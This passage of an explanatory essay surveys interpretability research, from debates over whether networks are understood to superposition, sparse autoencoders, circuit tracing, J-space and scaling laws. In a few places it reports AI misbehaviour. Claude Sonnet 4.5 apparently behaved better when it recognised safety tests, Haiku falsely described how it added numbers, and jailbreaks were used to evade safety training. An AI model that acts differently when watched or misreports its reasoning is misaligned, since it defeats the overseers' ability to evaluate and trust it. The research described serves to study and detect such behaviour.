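The claim was false in 2023, and no later result has made it true. Casado had described the problem as reasoning that is not "explainable", so the claim was about the computation that the weights perform. It can't be defended by pointing out that anyone can inspect every number in an open model.

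*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote in 2025 to accompany their book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes what happened after researchers noticed the statement. Neel Nanda, who by then ran an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false. When pressed, Casado conceded that it wasn't true.

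The letter's signers also included the economist Tyler Cowen, the programmer John Carmack and Yann LeCun, who had defended the use of unexplained methods in 2017. Carmack admitted that the statement was "clearly incorrect", but he had signed the letter without proofreading it and cared little about that point. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares knew, neither the firm nor any signer had told either government about the error.

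### The Deep Blue standard

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, calls trained models "giant inscrutable matrices". Each layer of a network stores its weights in one or more matrices, which are tables of numbers.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares used Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to explain what they would count as understanding. They say its builders could have stated the entire meaning of every number in the program, including the numbers it generated while running, and could have predicted with some confidence what changing one would do. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, mostly learn that a number is related to a topic, much as a biochemist might suspect that a protein is involved in Parkinson's disease. Yudkowsky and Soares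 think the field has reached less than a thousandth of the Deep Blue level of understanding, though they say they did not calculate the figure.

In late 2024, many chatbots wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which sentences most strongly activated each part of a small language model, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When they asked the small model about 9.9 and 9.11, some of the strongest activations were in parts associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

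Yudkowsky applauded, because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's "thought" in this way. He also noted that the same mistake would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

Yudkowsky and Soares were right that nobody in 2025 understood a large model's computation as well as IBM's engineers understood Deep Blue. But their standard is both too weak and too strict. Deep Blue judged positions by about 8,000 features, and its builders set most of the values by hand and adjusted them until the program played well. They could say what a number meant, such as the bonus for a well-placed rook, without having a theory of why it should be that size.

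A network can have an intelligible mechanism even if its individual numbers have no meaning. The 5 in the rescaled XOR network meant nothing apart from the 0.4 it multiplied. Nanda and colleagues could replace most of the neurons in their addition network with simple formulas with almost no loss in performance. Both networks would fail a test that checked each number for a meaning, although people understand how the networks work.

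Yudkowsky has also said that nobody has any idea what goes on inside these models. In forum arguments, critics replied that published research had already explained parts of some networks. One defender answered that no one alive could write a large network's algorithms by hand, and a critic objected that someone can know a video game thoroughly without being able to program it. Writing a network by hand is good evidence that someone understands it, though failing to do so is weak evidence that they don't. Chris Olah had already done this for one small part of an image recogniser, the curve detectors.

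### Would another kind of AI be easier to read?

If giant matrices are the problem, perhaps people should build AI out of something else. An essay on the forum LessWrong argued in 2023 that this probably wouldn't help, for these reasons:

- Intelligence may require huge numbers of simple, connected units. Every intelligent animal has a brain of this kind, and engineers who spent decades hand-designing systems to translate or recognise speech soon lost to networks.
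- Of the systems built this way, matrices are the easiest to study. Biological neurons fire at irregular times, and in an artificial brain made of physical parts, even measuring the strength of one connection could be a major undertaking.
- The difficulty comes from what the network has learned. Any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would have to represent nearly everything people write about, so it would be hard to understand whatever it was made of.

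The essay also objected to the word "inscrutable" because it treats people's confusion as a property of the object. An astronomer in 1600 might have called Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions inscrutable, but Johannes Kepler later used them to find his laws of planetary motion.

One reader pointed out that this comparison is flawed because Brahe's tables were measurements of the only solar system available, whereas weights are one of many ways to build an intelligent machine, and people could choose another. A second reader imagined programmers writing ChatGPT by hand. It would contain a chess engine, a routine for checking rhymes and a giant list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. If someone changed that entry to Canada, penguins would start appearing in the program's poems about Canada. The program would be enormous and contain as much knowledge as a network,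 but a person could find things in it.

This thought experiment separates how much a system knows from how tangled its knowledge is. The third argument, which resembles Lillicrap and Kording's, addresses only the amount. But the model's computation involved Bible verses even when the task was simply to compare 9.9 with 9.11, and training Stephen Wolfram's grids on a trivial task produced tangled solutions. So some of the difficulty must come from the structure that training produces.

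The essay's claim that nobody had a more readable alternative was better supported. It was true in 2023, and nobody has yet written the imaginary program or trained a readable model that can do what a chatbot does. The essay's author also agreed that networks with more separate parts, such as one for describing the world and another for setting goals, would probably be easier to interpret.

### Drugs, crops and the weather

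Casado told senators that people understood AI models. In December 2023, Thane Ruthenis argued in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* that much of the public already believed this. Ruthenis suggested that people think of AI as ordinary software, so they suppose a programmer wrote each of ChatGPT's abilities and knows how it works. Ruthenis based this claim on conversations and online comments, not a survey.

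One reader objected to the words "no idea". Engineers can usually explain why a bridge or an operating system behaves as it does, but such questions have no easy answer for some other useful things, including most medicines and cultivated plant varieties. Even so, the reader argued, telling the public that we have no idea how medicines work would be misleading.

Ruthenis accepted the classification but replied that things in the same class can differ in safety. Ruthenis argued that people feel at ease with AI partly because they believe somebody understands it, while they feel at ease with medicines for other reasons. Learning that nobody understands AI should therefore make them more worried about it, though not exactly as worried as they are about medicines. Another reader added that a medicine endangers only those who take it, and that nobody can limit the danger from an AI smarter than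 people in this way.

A clinical trial tests one drug on people with a particular illness, and doctors then prescribe that drug to similar patients. But users give a chatbot tasks that nobody tested, so David Cox's warning about predictions under new conditions applies more strongly to chatbots than to drugs.

Taken literally, "no idea" was false, and Ruthenis credited researchers with understanding architectures and training and with some insights into what the weights do. Ruthenis also wrote, correctly, that researchers had nothing remotely like a full understanding of the algorithms. The objection shows that the title summarized the argument poorly, but not that researchers knew more than Ruthenis thought.

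A different reader questioned how much this kind of understanding matters. The reader argued that engineers control a rocket's exhaust by shaping the rocket, even though nobody can trace what happens inside the exhaust in detail, and that people can likewise control a language model through its training. The reader predicted that every language model that is good at chess would turn out to have a lot of chess in its training data, and expected training to remain the usual way to change a model's behaviour even if interpretability became twenty times better.

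Much of that claim about how a training recipe affects behaviour is right, but it helps less with particular mistakes. Someone who knew that those chatbots' training data contained decimals, dates and Bible verses could not have predicted from that alone which of them would determine the answer to a question about 9.11. Another reader said that someone who wants to know how a car performs should drive it but should also look under the bonnet.

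### Amodei's essay

The most prominent admission of ignorance came from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In April 2025, he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". When a model summarises a financial document, he explained, nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake.

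Amodei repeated Olah's saying that AI systems are grown more than they are built. A gardener picks the species, the watering and the trellis, but not the position of each branch. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi make the same comparison in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) and conclude that researchers have to study networks as scientists study nature.

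Amodei said that people understand the recipe but not the computation, and he was right about both. Anthropic had identified more than 30 million features in one of its medium-sized models, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the share found so far would be about 3% at most.

Amodei was less convincing when he called this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Farmers bred crops long before anyone knew about genes, and brewers made beer without understanding yeast. In a footnote, he himself lists economies and snowflakes among the things that people understand in principle but not in detail. But it may be new for the makers of a technology to have a complete record of every step it takes and still be unable to explain the result.

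Amodei hoped for something like a medical scan that would reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power. He was very confident that one would exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027. This is a lower standard than Deep Blue's, since a scan can find a tumour without explaining how the brain thinks. The 2027 deadline has not passed, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (August 2026) still described interpreting networks with billions of weights as an unsolved problem.

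Everyone in this dispute wanted something from governments or the public. Andreessen Horowitz wanted fewer rules, Yudkowsky wants to stop the race to superhuman AI, and Amodei argued in his essay for more interpretability research and limits on chip exports to China. These motives are a reason to check the claims, but they don't make the claims false.

Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* makes this kind of criticism, though it accepts that Amodei was accurate about the connections between neurons. A companion piece by the same critic, Cybernetic Forests' *The Black Box Myth*, argues that the industry turns a real gap in knowledge into a mythology about itself. It says that people know why models write what they write ("it's the data") and that only the precise mechanism is unknown.

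Training data is part of the reason large neural networks work, but it doesn't determine which method a network learns. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks on the same sums, and some learned to add by the clock method and others by the pizza method. No one could have told from the training data alone which method each network used.

### Gyges on a poem about bees

Gyges goes further than Amodei in separating what people know about a model from what they don't. Gyges once asked Claude for a poem about bees in trochaic hexameter, a metre with six beats to the line. Gyges knows that Claude used that metre because the request specified it, and that Claude could write about bees because its training text includes poems and writing about bees. But each word also depended on every word of the request, all the earlier words of the poem, a small random factor and the weights. A summary of this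 tends to be either too vague to explain anything or too long to take in.

People can also understand a model more loosely, by reasoning from its objective. For example, to continue an argument between Alice and Bob, a model has to keep track of what each of them is like. People can also treat the model somewhat like a person, by being polite to it or explaining a problem again when it seems confused, and Gyges finds that this works up to a point. Even if people understood chatbots as well as psychologists understand humans, they would not understand them the way an engineer understands a refrigerator.

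One also cannot simply ask the model how it reached an answer. When a chatbot explains how it added two numbers, it may describe carrying digits as children do at school, but researchers who looked inside such a model found it doing something else. Gyges's account was accurate when written. According to that account, people know the recipe and have some practical skill in using models, but do not know the computation except in the few cases that researchers have worked out.

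### Known mechanism or unknown algorithm

In May 2026, three researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), wrote in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that it is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to say that nobody knows how networks work. In their view, people know the mechanism because they designed and built it, and they also know what a network is for and what mathematical function it is supposed to approximate. They argue that experts understand pendulums and databases, even though nobody can fully predict those either. They think that people who sell AI exploit the vagueness of the word "understanding" to make their products seem mysterious.

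Critics of the language used to describe AI have a point. Even Neel Nanda, who has produced one of the most complete explanations of a network, told 80,000 Hours that his team works on "mysterious black boxes that can do magical things".

In June, the programmer azakai replied with *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*, which used David Marr's three levels of description. People know a network's task, at the top level, and its arithmetic, at the bottom, but they usually don't know the algorithm in between. If you want to beat a chess program, for example, learning that it looks only three moves ahead lets you set a trap that takes four. Knowing that it plays chess, or having the computer in front of you, won't help.

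The Radboud researchers also ask why, if people understand a single unit, they should not understand thousands of them. One reason is that the XOR network's method of counting and cancelling appears nowhere in the description of a single neuron. The answer in azakai's essay is that large enough networks can in principle carry out any algorithm. That is true, but like the universal approximation theorem, it concerns what suitable weights could do, not what training produces. The addition networks are better evidence, because two with the same designer, task and arithmetic can use different methods.

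The preprint allows for one gap in our knowledge, the data a model has stored. But a language model is far smaller than its training text, so it has to compress that text. The writer Ted Chiang observed in 2023 that the best way to compress a million sums would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic. Nanda's network did much the same when it replaced its memorised answers with a method for adding. So asking what data a network has stored also means asking what algorithm it uses.

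Guest and colleagues were right about everything they listed as known, and right that being unable to predict a system is different from not understanding it, but they were wrong to conclude that experts have no serious gap in their understanding. McCloskey had already answered the argument from design in 1991, when he pointed out that the designer of a network doesn't choose the procedure the network learns.

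The reply agrees with the preprint that not knowing a network's algorithm is no reason to think the network is conscious. The unknown parts can be quite ordinary. In one test, azakai gave a language model a scene from an invented fantasy novel, in which a soldier shouts at a large man called Crevyzik to run. The model summarised it correctly, although that name was almost certainly not in its training text. Perhaps it sorts words into nouns and verbs and treats a name as a blank that anything can fill. Some evidence suggests that language models keep track of grammar, but in June 2026 nobody could describe the procedure in detail.

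## Tracing computations inside language models, 2022 to 2026

By the summer of 2026, researchers, mostly at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had spent four years looking for such procedures inside language models. Their first obstacle was that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated, such as cats and cars. The curve-detector group had already met this problem in an image network.

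### More features than neurons

The leading explanation is *superposition*, though Nick Cammarata, who worked on the curve detectors, later rejected it. This hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction instead of its own neuron. A layer of d neurons produces a list of d numbers, which is a point in a d-dimensional space. A feature's direction is another list of d numbers. The next layer reads how active the feature is by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If two features have perpendicular directions, neither affects the other's reading.

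A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The interference between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at 90°. If someone picks two directions at random, the chance that their cosine exceeds ε in size is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N directions form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair breaks the limit is below 1 as long as N² is no more than e^(dε²/2). Some set of N directions must then satisfy the limit, and N can be as large as

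N = e^(dε²/4)

With ε = 0.2, which allows angles between 78° and 102°, a space of 1,000 dimensions holds at least 22,000 directions. With ε = 0.1, a space of 10,000 dimensions holds at least 72 billion.

The interference adds up when many features are active at once, so superposition works well only if most features are usually inactive. This holds for most topics in text. For example, few sentences mention a particular bridge.

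*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on tiny networks. One network had to compress five numbers, each standing for a feature, into two and then recover all five. Some features mattered more than others. When all the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions forming a pentagon.

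Five features can fit into two numbers if their directions form a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart (cosine 0.31) and the others are 144° apart (cosine −0.81). Suppose that each direction has a length of 1.2, so that its dot product with itself is about 1.45, and that the model subtracts 0.45 from each feature's dot product before applying a ReLU. If only feature 1 is on, its output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its two neighbours get 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45 = 0, and the other two get negative totals, which the ReLU turns into 0, so all five outputs are correct.

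Suppose features 1 and 3 are both on. Their directions add up to a point exactly in the direction of feature 2. The network then outputs 0.45 for feature 2, which is off, and 0 for everything else, including the two features that are on. But if each feature is on only 1% of the time, then when one feature is on, there is only about a 4% chance that another is on too. The network can therefore represent three extra features with only occasional mistakes.

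Elhage and colleagues also found that small networks can do simple computations, such as taking absolute values, on features stored this way. If large models do the same, their neurons look meaningless partly because people are examining the wrong units. Each of the two numbers in the pentagon network responds to several features, yet the network is easy to explain.

### Sparse autoencoders and the Golden Gate Bridge

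If features are directions, somebody has to find them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that researchers train for this purpose on a model's activations. It takes the activations x from one layer, converts them into a much longer list of feature activations f, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here A, a and b are weights, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions of the features. Training minimises

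|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. In the pentagon, for example, direction 2 is equal to 1.62 times the sum of directions 1 and 3, so an autoencoder could rebuild the same point either from feature 2 at strength 1 or from features 1 and 3 at strength 1.62 each. The penalty on active features is more than three times as large for the second description, so training favours the first. If features rarely occur together, the first description is usually correct, though it is wrong when features 1 and 3 were both present.

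Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. People name the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic reported that it responded to pictures of the bridge as well as mentions in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. For a short time in May 2024, the public could talk to this version, which steered nearly every conversation towards the bridge.

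The demonstration proved that the direction influences what Claude writes, but not that "Golden Gate Bridge" fully describes the feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The label fits only the strongest activations. An explanation of a model's computation would also need to show how the model gets from one feature to the next, which a list of features leaves out.

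### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers tried to supply those steps in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out a method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the features that led to one particular word of output. It works like this:

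1. Train a *transcoder*. Unlike an autoencoder, which rebuilds its own input, a transcoder predicts what a model's neurons will output from the activations that go into them. Its features can therefore take the place of the neurons. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token.
2. Choose a prompt and run the model on it. Keep the model's own attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and add a correction wherever the transcoder gets the neurons' output wrong. For this prompt, the resulting *replacement model* has exactly the same output as the original.
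3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With the attention patterns fixed, a contribution is simply the first feature's activation times a weight, and the contributions add up.
4. Discard the features that matter least. Cutting their number by a factor of ten typically loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Label the remaining features, and group the similar ones by hand.
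6. Change some of the features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the diagram.

Haiku answers 95 when given "36+59=", and the graph contains several parallel paths to this answer. In one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In another, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates features for sums that end in 5. A third path works at an intermediate precision. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so this method reaches the answer without the carrying step taught in schools.

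The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Haiku needs some such intermediate step for a reason that recalls Minsky and Papert's proof about XOR. Suppose a feature adds an amount p that depends on the first number to an amount q that depends on the second, and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Whatever the amounts are,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

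If the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both pass the threshold that activates a feature, the total for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must pass it too. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed groups of features, setting each feature to the negative of its normal value. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of 92 mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The explanation was better at predicting which digit would change than at predicting its new value.

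A more impressive test used a citation to the journal *Polymer*, which published its 36th volume in 1995. Haiku gets the year right by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The "6 plus 9" feature is active here too, although nothing in the text looks like a sum. When the researchers replaced it with "9 plus 9", Haiku gave the year as 1998. The feature therefore had the predicted effect in a setting very different from the one where they had found it.

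When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it falsely described carrying the 1. The graph for this longer conversation had the same features as before and showed no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training separately produced the weights that add the numbers.

Other researchers had found that language models, like the small modular addition network, represent numbers partly as positions on circles. Ameisen and colleagues regard this as broadly the same method described differently, though some important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, have no description in terms of circles.

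The method also worked on some tasks that depend on facts about the world. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activated features for Texas as an intermediate step toward outputting "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This example suggests that a person can follow how a model combines two facts, even if, as Lillicrap and Kording had argued, no short description could contain all the facts in a network.

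### What the graphs leave out

By their own rough judgement, Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They stress that the examples they published are their successes, and that even these reveal only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

One large gap arises because the method holds attention patterns fixed instead of explaining them. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku chooses B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks option B as the one to pick, but it does not show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns.

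Nobody can interpret the corrections, which leaves another gap. When the researchers scrambled the letters in a request for malicious software, Haiku refused it, but they couldn't trace the refusal to its source because the graph at the scrambled words was almost entirely corrections. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a model sometimes answers only because a familiar name has switched off its "can't answer" features.

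The replacement model may also produce the right activations through different mechanisms from the original model's. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged widely over many layers. Some of their tests were also almost certain to pass, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so certain effects before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the model's answers, such as 98 and 1998.

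Naming features was difficult even for addition, where the researchers could plot each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had mistaken the "6 plus 9" feature for one that meant "the sum ends in 5" when they looked only at ordinary text. They expected such errors to be much worse for subtler concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal.

Each graph covers one prompt, so a general explanation would have to rely on the fixed weights between features. When Ameisen and colleagues looked at these weights, many of the strongest linked features that seemed unrelated. Millions of features share the same space, so two of them can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Such a weight comes close to being a magic number in the full sense, because it has no purpose to discover. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly,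 2025) calls this interference a central obstacle to understanding whole models.

### Google DeepMind changes course

In the same month, a team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had failed a practical test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights. Some requests included "jailbreaks", tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The researchers trained detectors on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected detectors built from a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar examples, because such detectors would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

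The comparison method was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. Each detector's score was the chance that it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. A detector using about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

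The autoencoders had also lost relevant information. When a linear probe used an original autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations, its score on unfamiliar requests fell by 0.048. Its wrong rankings rose from fewer than one in 1,000 to roughly one in 20.

The features did help expose a flaw in the data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless examples detected question marks. It worked because the harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed the flaw, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared autoencoders with simpler methods on many other detection tasks and found that adding them brought no consistent improvement.

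These results concern usefulness, and a feature can be real without being useful for a particular task. Smith and colleagues could not rule out that Gemma lacks a simple concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find. But they reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods. They made autoencoder research a lower priority but did not abandon it.

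By December 2025, the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team would use whatever methods helped with specific safety problems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, Nanda (2025) used an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of certain safety tests, apparently because it often recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing the activations on just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

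The DeepMind team thinks networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team reports little progress on the messy part and is willing to leave it unexplained, which concedes something to the magic numbers view for that part of the network.

One reader objected that people rarely make important discoveries by working towards a planned use. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if researchers keep only the work that beats simpler methods on some measure, they will select for results rather than understanding. With Sonnet 4.5, for example, subtracting a direction made the test more informative, but nobody learned from it how Claude recognises a test.

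### Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott had already argued in May 2025, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that the aim of mechanistic interpretability was itself the problem. They compared AI models to complex systems such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour people do not usually explain part by part. They doubted that anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and argued that years of work on one technique after another had produced little. They recommended working from the top down, by finding and controlling broad patterns of activation without first tracing the neurons and circuits behind them.

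The point about compression is close to Lillicrap and Kording's and has the same weakness, since an explanation of how Haiku adds doesn't have to include everything else Haiku learned in training. The article's opening claim that the field "has failed to provide insight into AI behavior" was also too strong. Anthropic had published the addition graph two months earlier, and changing its features had changed Haiku's answers mostly as expected. The newsletter version said that DeepMind was deprioritizing mechanistic interpretability as a whole, but at that point the team had said this only of sparse autoencoders.

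Their practical advice has held up better. Linear probes and the direction that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 are both top-down methods, and they did better at their tasks than more detailed methods. Dario Amodei's essay, which Hendrycks and Hiscott criticised, offers a partial reply, since the equivalent of a medical scan that he hopes for wouldn't have to explain every weight. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious aim more directly in December, arguing that researchers were finding steadily simpler and more faithful circuits. His main evidence came from networks that his own team had trained to be readable.

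### Working on the weights themselves

Autoencoders and transcoders describe activations, and it takes further work to relate these to the weights that produce them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, discussed the flaws of this approach. That same month, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and others proposed an alternative called *parameter decomposition*, which splits the weights θ into components that add up to the original:

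θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ

The components are trained so that each is as simple as possible and only a few matter for any one input. In the pentagon network, the ideal component would hold the weights for a single feature. When only feature 1 is on, one could delete the other four components and still get the right output. The researchers recovered such components from toy networks of this kind, and a second version of the method, from June 2025, worked on slightly larger ones. The method is very appealing because the components add up to the real weights, so a successful decomposition leaves no unexplained remainder. But these were small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew.

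Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training method instead. In November 2025, they published *weight-sparse transformers*, language models trained so that almost all their weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few enough connections for a person to follow.

One of these models learned to end quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. An early neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next. This circuit still worked when the researchers deleted the rest of the network. On a set of simple tasks like this one, the circuits in these models were about 16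 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

So how readable the weights are depends partly on how the model is trained, but at present a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro has trillions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* found no sign that inherently readable models would become efficient enough to compete with the best ones.

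### Words that a model doesn't write

In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers published *natural language autoencoders*, which convert a model's activations into English descriptions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the network writing the descriptions may make things up.

A method from July avoids that second problem because it has no separate network to do the writing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* asks which words a model's current activations make it more likely to write, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations h affects those of the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

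J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying the current activations by J, and then by the weights the model uses to choose its next word, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. Because J is an average, the scores reflect what the activations tend to make the model say in general, not just in the present text. The researchers call the patterns that correspond to small sets of words the *J-space*, after the Jacobian, the mathematical term for a table of slopes like J.

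Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but it appears in the J-space partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. They also replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" while asking about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to match. Evidently, several different computations use the same stored word.

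The researchers also tested whether these patterns have more effect than others that carry the same idea. They split Claude Sonnet 4.5's representation of a concept into a part made of at most 16 word patterns and the rest. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. But when they used it to change what Claude reported thinking of, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally strong change using the rest.

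Without its J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and could find facts in a passage, but its score on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish text, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so writing Spanish apparently doesn't depend on this word.

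The name "workspace" comes from a theory of how information becomes available to consciousness in the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities between Claude's workspace and the version of the theory they helped develop. Anthropic says its experiments do not show that Claude has experiences. Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

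The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Anthropic doesn't know what determines which words enter the J-space. The spider experiment shows an intermediate result that Claude uses, but not how its weights produce "spider" from "spins webs" or 8 from "spider".

### How much researchers have explained

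Published figures for how much of a large model people can account for measure quite different things.

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for which the researchers found an attribution graph satisfying | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% |
| Transcoder's error in reproducing the neurons' output | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Next tokens that still match when a transcoder replaces the neurons, without corrections | An 18-layer test model | 50% |
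| Variation in activations that lies in the J-space | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At most 10% |

An error of 21.7% doesn't mean that people understand the other 78.3%, because they would also need correct labels for the features and an account of the attention patterns. The 50% comes from a fairly hard test, since Ameisen and colleagues left out the tokens that the model predicted most confidently. The last figure is a poor measure of the J-space's importance, given how badly Claude reasons without it. None of these numbers come from the best models of late 2026, as Haiku dates from October 2024 and Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

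Researchers held explanations of small networks to much stricter standards. The explanation of modular addition accounted for nearly all of a network's behaviour on every possible input, and compact proofs could guarantee a network's accuracy. By either standard, researchers have explained almost none of any large language model.

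## Laws of training and the proposed mechanics of learning, 2020 to 2026

Engineers can predict some things about a large language model before training it. They can estimate its loss from its size and the amount of text it will train on, and they can choose its learning rate by experimenting on a model more than a hundred times smaller. Neither method requires interpreting the model's weights. In April 2026, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors argued that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory.

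### A formula for the loss

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models follows *power laws*. Each tenfold increase in size, data or computing cuts the loss by the same proportion. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights and fitted this formula to the results:

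L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the cost of having a limited number of weights, and the third is the cost of limited training. With constants that other researchers later corrected, the formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

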